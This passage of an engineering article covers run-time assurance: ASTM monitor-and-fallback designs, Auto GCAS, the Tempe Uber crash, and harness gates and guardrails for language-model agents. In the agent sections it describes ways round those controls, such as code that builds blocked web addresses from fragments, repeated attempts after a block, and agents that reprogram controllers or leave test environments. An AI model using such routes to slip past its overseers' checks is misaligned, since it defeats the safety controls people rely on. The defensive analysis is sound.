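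Sha also asked whether building two different versions of a program makes a system more reliable. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo reports that having two versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture, and that having a simple, reliable core matters more. The runway sign classifier looks weak by that standard because both of its networks are too complex to serve as the core.

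The aviation version is F3269, from the American standards organisation ASTM, which wrote it mainly for drones and first published it in 2017. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the current edition, defines five parts:

| Part | What it does | Assured? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Performs the task, for example with a neural network | No |
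| Input manager | Checks data before the other assured parts use it | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Decides whether the system is about to become unsafe | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one source of commands | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system safe, and if possible brings it back to normal operation | Yes |

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the four assured parts need the assurance level that the complex function's task would otherwise require. If a failure could be catastrophic, all four need DAL A. The complex function itself needs no assurance, whereas the allocation rules for large aeroplanes would still require DAL C for it.

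### One control cycle

Take a car whose learned planner uses camera images to choose the acceleration ten times a second. A stationary obstacle lies ahead. Each cycle goes like this:

1. The input manager reads the speed from the wheel sensors and the distance from a radar. It rejects impossible or old values and checks that the two agree. At 20 metres per second (m/s), the distance should shrink by about 2 metres per cycle.
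2. The planner proposes an acceleration.
3. The monitor works out where the car would be after one more cycle under the planner, and whether the brakes could still stop it from there.
4. The switch sends either the planner's command or the fallback's braking command to the car.
5. If the fallback is in control, the monitor decides whether to hand control back.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *latched* designs, in which the fallback keeps control until a release condition holds, from *unlatched* designs, in which it returns control to the model as soon as the state is safe again. A car with an unlatched design might brake, release the brake, accelerate and brake again several times a second. Engineers call this *chattering*, and ASTM tells designers to prevent it.

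The monitor doesn't use the planner's camera or depend on how the planner works. But if they share a computer, the monitor relies on partitioning to protect it from the planner's code.

### Why the switch must happen before the limit

The monitor has to keep the system inside the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback controller can go on obeying the safety rule. A system can obey the rule now and still be outside this set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

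For a stationary obstacle, a state is recoverable if

d ≥ v·τ + v² / (2a)

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, τ the delay before the brakes take effect and *a* the deceleration. With a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h), a delay of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 m

When the car is 30 metres from the obstacle, a collision is already certain. Even if the monitor switches then, the car travels 10 metres during the delay and 20 metres under braking, and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

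Switching at 35 metres is too late for a monitor that checks ten times a second, because the threshold has to allow for the worst the planner could do between checks. If the planner accelerates at 3 m/s² for one more cycle, the car travels 2 metres, reaches 20.3 m/s and then needs 35.9 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 38 metres, or at 40 metres if the radar can overestimate the distance by 2 metres.

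ASTM therefore requires two limits. The outer limit, called the *predefined bounds*, is the one the system must never cross, here contact with the obstacle. The inner limit is the *trigger threshold*, here 40 metres. To set the threshold, designers have to measure every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

They also have to account for what the fallback can do. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the same car needs 60 metres to stop. A monitor that still switches at 40 metres would let the car hit the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s.

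The system's *coverage* is the set of situations where the monitor can detect the danger and the fallback can deal with it. The system is protected only in those situations. If the radar has a range of 100 metres, the formula allows about 130 km/h on the dry road but only 95 km/h on the wet one. ASTM requires designers to calculate this coverage and keep the system within it, so however good the planner is, it shouldn't drive faster than 95 km/h in the wet.

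An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to end in a manoeuvre it can keep flying, such as circling clear of the terrain. The recoverable set for a real aircraft is often too complicated to write as a formula. The computer can instead simulate the fallback from the current state in every cycle and check that the path stays safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

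### A simple risk sum

An unsafe command from the model can cause harm in three ways. The monitor may miss it, a single cause may have defeated both the model and the monitor, or the switch or fallback may fail when needed. Suppose the model issues *U* unsafe commands per hour, a share β of them has a cause that also defeats the monitor, the monitor misses a fraction *m* of the rest, and the switch or fallback fails on a fraction *f* of demands. Then, for small *m* and *f*,

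rate of harm ≈ U(1 − β)m + Uβ + U(1 − β)f

The following numbers are invented for illustration: U = 10⁻³ per hour, β = 1%, and *m* and *f* both 10⁻⁴.

| Cause of harm | Calculation | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses the command | 10⁻³ × 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One cause defeats model and monitor | 10⁻³ × 0.01 | 10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Switch or fallback fails | 10⁻³ × 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
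| Total | | 10.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The monitor misses only one command in 10,000, but it reduces the risk by a factor of only about 100 because the 1% common-cause share makes up 98% of the remaining risk. Cutting the monitor's miss rate to a tenth would lower the remaining risk by less than 1%, while halving the common-cause share would lower it by almost half.

A better model also helps, since *U* appears in every term. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

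### Ground collisions in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the most convincing service record. The US Air Force has used it on F-16 fighters since 2014. Here the pilot is the untrusted function, and the system compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

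The recoverable set here depends on how much height the aircraft loses while recovering. In a 30-degree dive at 250 m/s, it loses 125 metres for every second it spends rolling upright. On a simplified calculation, the pull-up then takes roughly another 210 metres.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

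The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when equipment it depends on has failed. In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start the recovery themselves when they felt they had to, to find out when an automatic recovery would annoy them. The developers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can reduce the safety margin for low flying or turn the system off.

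The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, counts 12 and 13. Neither count is dated, and deciding whether an aircraft would have crashed without the system takes judgement, though there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves on the F-22, which uses a different version, while Lockheed Martin counts only one of them as definite.

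The US Navy is also about to install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

This is good evidence that conventional code can override an unreliable controller at the last moment without interfering with its normal operation. A learned controller is a harder case in one respect, because it might approach the limit many times an hour, whereas pilots seldom fly towards the ground by mistake. Each approach would test the monitor and fallback again.

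A single fault can disable both a system and its safeguard if they depend on the same component. In January 2026 Taiwan's air force lost an F-16V that did not yet have Auto GCAS. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot had reported a fault in the mission computer and could not see the aircraft's flight path or determine its altitude. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te warned against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS, because it takes data from the same computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

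### Taxiing with a badly trained network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an early demonstration with a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by using camera images to estimate its distance from the centreline. The main requirement for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for this task, was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

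Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built three monitors that estimate the same distance without machine learning:

- The first adds up the aircraft's movements from satellite navigation (GPS) velocities.
- The second looks for the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection, and also corrects the GPS estimate.
- The third adds up measured accelerations, and the system uses it when the other two are unavailable.

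A selector picks the monitor with the smallest estimated error. A contingency manager then orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct.

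To provoke unsafe steering, the team trained two versions of the network badly. One was trained only on morning images and then taxied the aircraft at 4 p.m., while the other was trained only on afternoon images and taxied at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

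The acceleration monitor is useful only for a short time. If its sensor is wrong by a constant 0.01 m/s², the position error after *t* seconds is ½ × 0.01 × t², which reaches 1.5 metres after about 17 seconds. The monitor has to track the uncertainty in its position estimate and halt the aircraft before the estimate becomes useless.

Taxiing is also a favourable case because the aircraft can stop and a database shows where the runway is. The team planned to work next on collision avoidance in the air, which has neither advantage, and later published *Flight test of a collision avoidance neural network with run-time assurance*.

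### Limits of physics and limits of perception

Auto GCAS and the taxiing monitors check physical quantities, such as height, speed and distance from a known line. Conventional code can check these with a few formulas and sensors that don't depend on the model. The same approach works for keeping a drone inside a permitted area or limiting the force of a robot arm.

Perception is harder to monitor. If an obstacle detector reports an empty road, there is no formula for checking whether the camera image contains a pedestrian. A monitor that could do this reliably would itself be a pedestrian detector, and probably another neural network. Cofer raises this as a potential problem for the whole approach and asks whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component.

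A less demanding option is to monitor for signs that the network is unreliable instead of checking its answer. The monitor can compare the input with the training data or look for unusual patterns of activity inside the network. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) extracts rules about internal activity from TaxiNet and compares taxiing with and without them. It also calculates the probability that the aircraft aborts because the rules reject a set number of images in a row.

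That number is a compromise between avoiding needless aborts and responding quickly to real failures. Suppose the rules wrongly reject 10% of good images, independently, at 30 images a second. If three rejections in a row cause an abort, the aircraft will stop needlessly about every 37 seconds. Requiring six reduces needless stops to about one every ten hours, but lets a real failure continue for another tenth of a second. Successive images aren't independent, so false rejections would cluster and cause more aborts than this calculation predicts.

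*Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* presents a method that works out what a system's conventional components need the perception network to get right, turns those assumptions into monitors, and estimates how often the network would violate them. Developers can then see how restrictive a monitor would be before they install it. But the monitor still needs evidence at run time that an assumption has failed, and there may be none when the network misses a pedestrian and reports high confidence.

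A monitor can replace some perception questions with physical measurements. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can show that something occupies the road ahead without identifying it. Conventional code can then check the rule "don't drive into occupied space". But steam, spray and plastic bags also occupy space, so the rule produces false alarms. Attempts to suppress such alarms contributed to a fatal crash.

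### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system and a safety driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s). It was then roughly 110 metres away and could have stopped in about 28 metres by braking hard. The system changed its classification of her several times, labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle.

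Those were perception errors, but the surrounding software made them much worse. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A person walking steadily across the road moves about 4 metres in three seconds, enough to show where they are heading. Without the earlier positions, the system sometimes treated her as stationary and didn't predict that she would enter the car's path.

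The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber had been concerned about false alarms, its software then held back hard braking for one second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the driver to take over. A simple calculation suggests that immediate braking at 7 m/s² from 43 mph would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph. After the delay, the software calculated that even maximum braking couldn't prevent the collision, so, as designed, it sounded a warning and began to slow the car only gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

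Volvo's automatic emergency braking could have acted as an independent fallback, but Uber had disabled it whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake controller could not prioritize between the two systems' commands. ASTM's requirement for exactly one source of commands addresses the second problem. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

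The investigators named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. The software relied on the driver as the fallback for any emergency it couldn't handle, but it warned the driver only about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Uber later removed the one-second delay, changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

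Engineers could have found all three weaknesses by reviewing ordinary code and design decisions, without explaining the network's weights, although a better network might have recognised Herzberg sooner.

### Trials on drones and robots

Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of drones for use over cities, in which a safety system runs independently of the unassured autopilot. The system assesses risk during the flight and can start a contingency plan automatically or through the pilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), which has a contributor from AFRL, describes networks that learned to inspect a spacecraft by trial and error. The researchers tested these learned controllers in flight with run-time assurance on drones, where a mistake is far less serious than in orbit.

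The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS worked with Hitachi on an industrial robot arm from August 2024 to March 2025. The institute's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated arm that learned to carry a workpiece to a target while a person entered the workspace in various ways. The institute surrounded the learned planner with an "AI Safety Envelope" of protective, monitoring and checking measures. The design follows ISO/IEC's architectural advice, which covers both switching to another controller and using a supervisor to keep the AI within fixed limits.

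The team ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure raised the share that ended safely, and combining them all raised it further. The envelope also stopped the robot in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely, but the institute judged the lost productivity acceptable.

The project summary gives no percentages, so outsiders can't judge that balance. Even 10,000 scenarios without an accident would show only that the accident rate is below about one in 3,300, at 95% confidence, and only for the movements the simulated person made. The robot also had an easy fallback, since an arm can usually just stop.

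### False alarms, missing fallbacks and incomplete rules

False alarms can cause harm. Suppose the monitor in the risk sum brakes hard without reason once in 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of these stops injures someone in the car behind. That adds 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, ten times as many as the monitor's misses add. Making the monitor more sensitive could then increase the total risk.

People may also switch off a safeguard that they find unreliable. One pilot told the Auto GCAS researchers that a single false recovery would probably be enough to get the system switched off. The right balance between false alarms and missed hazards depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors should reopen at the slightest doubt, because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds.

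Some situations have no safe fallback. A car can stop on most roads, but stopping on a level crossing is dangerous. An aircraft that is low on fuel may be unable to abandon its approach. ASTM requires operation to be restricted to places where a fallback exists. A system can also have several fallbacks. An automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine manoeuvres, and a monitor can wait to act until only one of them would still work. ASTM also allows a person to be the fallback, but the Tempe crash shows that a person is little protection if they aren't watching or get the warning too late.

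Separate sensors reduce the share of common-cause failures, but bad weather can still degrade several sensors at once. Engineers can't see this effect in drawings, so they may have to measure it in trials.

The monitor also enforces only the rules that someone wrote down. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes a systematic way to find these rules for a neural-network autopilot for formation flight. The researchers analysed how the aircraft and its controllers could interact unsafely, and derived constraints on collisions and on leaving the permitted area. Reviewers can check a short list of such constraints much more easily than a network's behaviour. But if the list leaves out the turbulent wake behind the lead aircraft, the monitor will not stop the autopilot from flying into it.

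Rules can also conflict. A ground-collision monitor may command a climb when a traffic monitor commands a descent. ASTM requires an *arbitrator* to choose between them, and engineers must also specify the arbitrator's priorities correctly.

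## Software that constrains language-model agents

A language model outputs only text, and an *agent harness* carries out the actions that the text describes. In LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, the harness passes the user's request to the model, and the model replies with an action, such as a program to run or a payment to make. The harness executes the action, adds the result to the text the model sees, and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the task is finished. The harness also holds the passwords, stores the agent's memory and determines which tools the model can use.

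Every action an agent takes passes through the harness, which is conventional code, before it has any effect. This makes the harness a natural place for run-time assurance. But the monitors for aircraft and cars check only a few physical quantities, while an agent might send an email, delete a file or heat a reactor, so harness developers first have to work out which checks conventional code can make.

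### What ordinary code can decide

| Part of the harness | What it does | Can a fixed rule decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Checks that the tool, file or account is on the list for this task | Yes |
| Argument types | Checks that a value is a number, in the right unit and format | Yes |
| Limits | Caps spending, speed, force or the size of a change | Yes |
| Isolation | Confines the agent's programs to their own memory, files and network | Yes |
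| Logging | Records each proposal, decision and action | Yes |
| Stop command | Halts the agent and keeps it halted | Yes |
| Harm check | Judges whether a request would help someone do harm | No |
| Plan check | Judges whether a plan is a sensible way to do what the user wants | No |

Developers call almost all software that constrains agents "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announces a study of that term, *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, and questions whether the idea is too simple. It looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. The criticism is fair because the term covers both a spending cap and a second language model that reads the first one's output. These need different kinds of evidence.

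Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes that a rule suits automatic enforcement if the software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear-cut, it needs little social or ethical judgement, and the harm from breaking it would be hard to undo. Koch applies this to an agent that buys supplies for a company. Code can enforce a rule that only approved vendors receive orders, or that a person must approve any purchase above €5,000. It can't enforce a rule that the ranking of suppliers should be fair, so Koch leaves that to the system's design, regular audits and human review.

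Code standards fit the approved-vendor rule well. The rule needs a few lines of code, each traceable to a requirement, and testers can try vendor names that are on the list, missing from it or misspelled. This evidence would show that the code follows the list, but not that the list is right.

A harm check is usually another learned model. As with the runway detector, code standards can cover the program that runs the model but not what the model has learned. The requirement is also vague, because it doesn't specify whether to block a question about the lethal dose of a sedative, which might come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning.

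Some learned guards replace dangerous actions with safer ones instead of only refusing them. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that refusal can cause an accident, for example if an agent steering a car stops giving commands in front of an obstacle. They trained a small language model by trial and error in simulators to predict whether an action would lead to harm later, and to replace it if so. In simulated driving and shopping, the model kept agents away from collisions and overspending. Such a guard may well reduce dangerous actions, but ASTM's standard requires both the monitor and the recovery function to be assured, and here a neural network does both jobs.

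### A gate between an agent and a reactor

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes language-model agents operating a plant in Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The agents change *set points*, the target values for conventional controllers. Every command goes through one piece of code, which checks that the set point is on the allowed list, that the value is in range and that no person has changed the plant recently. The code then enforces limits on the size of each change, the hourly and cumulative totals, and the waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the code writes the new value, reads it back and logs the result. In live runs, the agents brought the controlled quantity into its target band 12 times out of 14.

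An invented example shows how engineers might grade such a gate. An agent proposes a new temperature set point for a chemical reactor every five minutes. Separately, a conventional high-temperature trip with its own thermometer cuts off the heating if the reactor gets too hot. The gate has three requirements:

- *Range:* accept only changes to the temperature set point, and only values from 60 to 80 °C.
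- *Rate:* reject any change of more than 2 °C, or any that would bring the total of all changes in the past hour above 5 °C.
- *Stop:* once an operator presses the stop button, reject every proposal until an operator resets the gate.

To assign a provisional level, the engineers estimate how much risk the gate has to remove. They assume that without it the agent would set a dangerous temperature once in two years, and that the trip fails once in 200 demands. The accident rate would then be

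1/2 × 1/200 = 1/400 per year

If the owner will accept one such accident in 10,000 years, the gate must reduce the rate by a factor of 25. It may therefore let through at most one dangerous proposal in 25, a probability of 0.04, which corresponds to SIL 1.

The level is provisional because "once in two years" is a guess about how a language model behaves. If a replacement model made dangerous proposals more than once a year, the engineers would have to use the hourly range instead of the on-demand one. They would also have to show that nothing can disable the gate and the trip together.

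The tests then trace to the requirements:

| Requirement | Current set point | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 79 °C | Propose 80 °C | Accept |
| Range | 79 °C | Propose 80.1 °C | Reject |
| Range | 79 °C | Propose the value "not a number" | Reject |
| Range | 79 °C | Propose a new pressure set point | Reject |
| Rate | 70 °C | Propose 72 °C | Accept |
| Rate | 70 °C | Propose 72.1 °C | Reject |
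| Rate | 74 °C, after rising from 70 °C within the hour | Propose 75.5 °C | Reject |
| Stop | 70 °C | Press stop, then propose 71 °C | Reject |
| Stop | 70 °C | Press stop, restart the gate's computer, then propose 71 °C | Reject |

"Not a number" is a special value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. In most programming languages, testing whether it is greater or less than another value always gives "false". Code that rejects values below 60 or above 80 would therefore accept it, but code that accepts only values from 60 to 80 would reject it.

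The gate is useful only if the agent has no other route to the plant. One incident at Joo and Kim's plant was a series of set-point changes from outside the agent's server, which a gate on the agent's own path can't stop. An agent that could reprogram the controller could also remove the limits. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant with four levels of powers that writes programs for industrial controllers. The assistant can give advice freely, but it shows code only on request, the engineer triggers compilation, and nothing reaches the controller until the engineer confirms.

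### When a permitted change is the wrong one

The gate could pass every test and still let the agent cause an accident. A set point of 78 °C is in range, but today's batch may contain an ingredient that decomposes at 76 °C. The agent might raise the temperature because a faulty sensor reads low. It might leave the set point at 75 °C when the cooling water fails and the reactor needs to be cooler, and the gate cannot lower the set point because it can only block changes. The rate limit also allows a steady climb from 60 to 80 °C in a little over three hours.

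These cases count against the target of 0.04. If more than 4% of the agent's dangerous proposals satisfy all three rules, even flawless code can't meet the target. The engineers would then have to add rules, such as a separate limit for each recipe, or rely more on the trip.

Better information can lead models to make fewer such errors. Joo and Kim gave four models a written description of the Korean plant that included lessons its operators had learned, such as that a status flag can show normal operation while the drying unit is cycling abnormally. They then tested the models on nine tasks from the plant's records. The share of trials in which the models avoided the most tempting mistake rose by about 20 percentage points. This improvement is substantial, but it lies in a part of the system that code standards can't be used to grade.

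*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tests a more sophisticated gate on a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by boiling. Before each change, the gate uses a copy of the column's current state to simulate the next 30 minutes under the proposed set points. If the simulation breaks any of nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and valves, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last set points it accepted.

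In one operating condition, the ungated agent stopped aiming for the required purity in 6 out of 10 runs and took whatever purity the column had drifted to as its new target. With the gate in place, the early steps of this drift still passed all nine checks, because each was harmless for the next half hour. The gate blocked later steps, which cut the accumulated error in the worst runs from 11.5 to 0.8. But by then the last accepted target had already drifted, and in one case the gate rejected the agent's attempt to return to the right value. Adding one line to the agent's instructions stopped the drift in all ten runs.

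The gate also had a badly placed limit, although its code followed the specification in every case. The upper safety limit was exactly the required purity of 99%, so tiny overshoots counted as violations. This caused 534 of the gate's 590 interventions and, in one operating condition, ended all 50 runs at the first step. Rosenthal's abstract describes 318 of the blocked proposals as actively harmful, but only 56 interventions had a cause other than this limit, so the limit accounts for at least 262 of the 318.

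### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules of this kind for many sorts of agent. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. One rule takes effect when a robot arm is about to pour something. It stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, which includes a houseplant but not a laptop. Other rules ask the user for permission, carry out a fixed action, or tell the language model to reconsider, which leaves the decision with the model that caused the problem.

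They tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Test | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 risky requests in 25 categories | Tried to run code 422 times | Flagged 333 of these |
| Controls a robot arm | Ten categories of dangerous task | Completed up to 79% of a category | Completed none |
| Drives a simulated car | Eight situations in which the car had broken traffic rules | Broke the rules | Complied in all eight |

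The rules slightly reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed, from 59% to 54%. Checking the conditions took only one to three milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

The paper reports that the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, but its own counts give 333 out of 422, or 79%. The figure is 91% without two categories in which the agent ran code that did not contain the flaw it had been asked for. Excluding them is reasonable, but the paper doesn't mention doing so. People then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 of them as harmless.

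OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules, but these were less successful. They caught 87% of the risky code and kept the car within the law in five of the eight situations. For the robot arm, Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught 71% of dangerous tasks (the recall), but elsewhere they give 96% for what seems to be the same quantity. One rule protected only the configuration files in o1's examples, and another banned all pouring, including watering the plants.

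Rules that check a program's text can also miss prohibited actions. One AgentSpec rule searches the code for web addresses that aren't on an approved list, so a program that assembles an address from fragments might get past it. A firewall that the agent can't alter would block the connection however the program was written. Isolation needs testing too. In 2026, two AI companies disclosed that agents had left their test environments.

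### Why 90% on a benchmark is not SIL 1

A guard that stops 90% of unsafe actions fails on one in ten demands, so it reduces risk by a factor of 10. In IEC 61508, SIL 1, the lowest level, covers probabilities of failure on demand from 0.01 to 0.1, which puts this guard at the bottom of that level. A guard that stops 79% reduces risk by a factor of less than 5, which is too low for any SIL. Both factors are below the 25 needed for the reactor gate.

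Even 91% on a benchmark wouldn't establish SIL 1, because the probability of failure in the field depends on which demands occur there. AgentSpec's rules flagged all 26 programs that visited risky websites, but only 3 of the 25 that could leak secrets indirectly, for example through their timing. If an agent's dangerous programs were split evenly between these two kinds, the rules would catch 56%. The researchers also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark, but an agent in service will meet risks that nobody has described.

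The samples are often small as well. Complying in eight out of eight traffic situations shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below 31%, assuming the eight are independent and representative. Showing that it is within the SIL 1 limit would take 29 such situations without a failure.

An agent whose program is blocked may write another one, whereas the pressure on a relief valve doesn't depend on whether the valve opened last time. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 52%. A safety integrity level (SIL) also requires evidence about hardware and development methods, which a benchmark doesn't supply.

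### Sovereign Agentic Loops

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, propose taking away the agent's power to execute anything. The model produces only a structured proposal with an action, a target, parameters and a reason. For example, it might propose shutting down a server because its memory is full. Separate software then does the following:

1. It replaces real server names and account numbers with temporary labels before the model sees them, and translates the labels back afterwards.
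2. It checks the proposal against fixed policies, using the true state of the system.
3. It compares the model's reason with measurements. If the model wants to shut down a server for high processor use and the processor is at 15%, the software rejects the proposal.
4. It issues a short-lived password that works only for the approved action.
5. It adds the proposal, the decision and the evidence to a log in which each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so that later tampering shows.

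If any of these steps fails, nothing happens.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 10,000 simulated requests to a cloud computing service. It blocked all 2,500 unsafe requests and allowed all 7,500 harmless ones. It blocked 2,325 requests because they broke a policy and 175 because the reason given didn't match the measurements. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds.

He and Yu assembled the requests themselves, using a simulated model to produce the unsafe ones. If the 2,500 demands had come from field use instead, the absence of failures would put the failure probability below about 0.12% at 95% confidence, which is within the range for SIL 2. The perfect separation of safe from unsafe requests suggests that the test contained few hard cases. An agent that gives a true reason for a bad decision would also pass the comparison with measurements.

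They also prove that the system executes only actions that its policies allow. The proof assumes that every change goes through this software, which engineers can enforce by keeping all the passwords in it. It also assumes that the software has all the information it needs to judge whether an action is correct and safe, so it doesn't cover missing information, the hardest hazard to control. In the reactor example, the software would need to know about the ingredient that decomposes at 76 °C.

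### Contracts in three layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. Their example is a care robot that must visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water to anyone who needs it.

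The *user layer* checks the plan before the robot moves. It rejects a plan that would send the robot into a room during rest hours or take a camera into a bathroom. The *operational layer* checks the state of the building and blocks the visit to room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. While the robot moves, the *functional layer* controls its speed and force, and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

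Each layer has an *assume-guarantee contract*. If its assumption holds, the layer guarantees a result with some probability, and the next layer assumes that result. For example, the user layer assumes that the request comes from an authorised person and guarantees a plan that visits only permitted rooms. The operational layer relies on that guarantee.

The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold. If their probabilities are *p*ᵤ, *p*ₒ and *p*f, then whatever the relationship between the layers,

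P(safe) ≥ pᵤ + pₒ + pf − 2

Three layers at 99% give at least 97%, and three at 90% give only 70%. The exact figure is a product:

P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

The paper also proposes a tighter lower bound, which adds to the first formula the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but this bound is not valid. If all three layers fail on the same 1% of tasks, it gives 97% + 3% = 100%, while the true figure is 99%. The error occurs when a single cause makes every layer fail, which could easily happen if all three depend on the same language model. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which is 99% in this example.

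Bensalem and colleagues leave three problems open:

- *Estimating the probabilities.* Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so a thousand steps from ten tasks aren't a thousand independent trials. Uncertainty about each layer also accumulates in the final figure, and a new model requires new estimates.
- *Coping with change.* A conventional contract promises nothing once its assumption fails. They want guarantees that weaken gradually as conditions depart from those assumed, but this requires a measure of how far apart two plans are in meaning, and nobody has a suitable one.
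- *Several agents together.* One agent can mislead another through messages that look harmless individually. The user layer checks a person's request, but not what other agents send.

The architecture is a useful way to allocate checks, and the functional layer could use conventional, assured code. But the paper's title is stronger than its argument supports. According to the appendix, certification in a single layer is logically possible, but any adequate design must reproduce the three stages in some form. The formulas can't yet support a SIL or any other numerical claim without estimates of the probabilities.

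### What critical-systems practice offers, and where it may not fit

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare the traditional assurance of critical systems with the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies. They divide the traditional process into eight steps, from describing the system's environment to presenting an assurance case.

Bloomfield and Rushby blame accidents such as the 737 MAX crashes on poor safety requirements and hazard analysis. AI companies mostly don't set safety requirements or analyze hazards for specific uses. Instead, they attack their own models to find weaknesses and then adjust the models, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend independent guards, particularly where checking an answer is easier than producing it.

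They also argue that a company can't achieve the reliability that critical systems need by doing more of what it does for everyday products, because critical systems require different methods and far more evidence.

An obvious objection is that assurance takes too long. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call the established verification methods slow and expensive, and the ED-324 committee has been working on its draft since before language-model agents were invented and connected to industrial plants. A company that releases several models a year can't wait that long for each one, but a gate doesn't have to change with every model. The three reactor rules could stay the same for years, although the engineers would have to reconsider how often a new model makes dangerous proposals.

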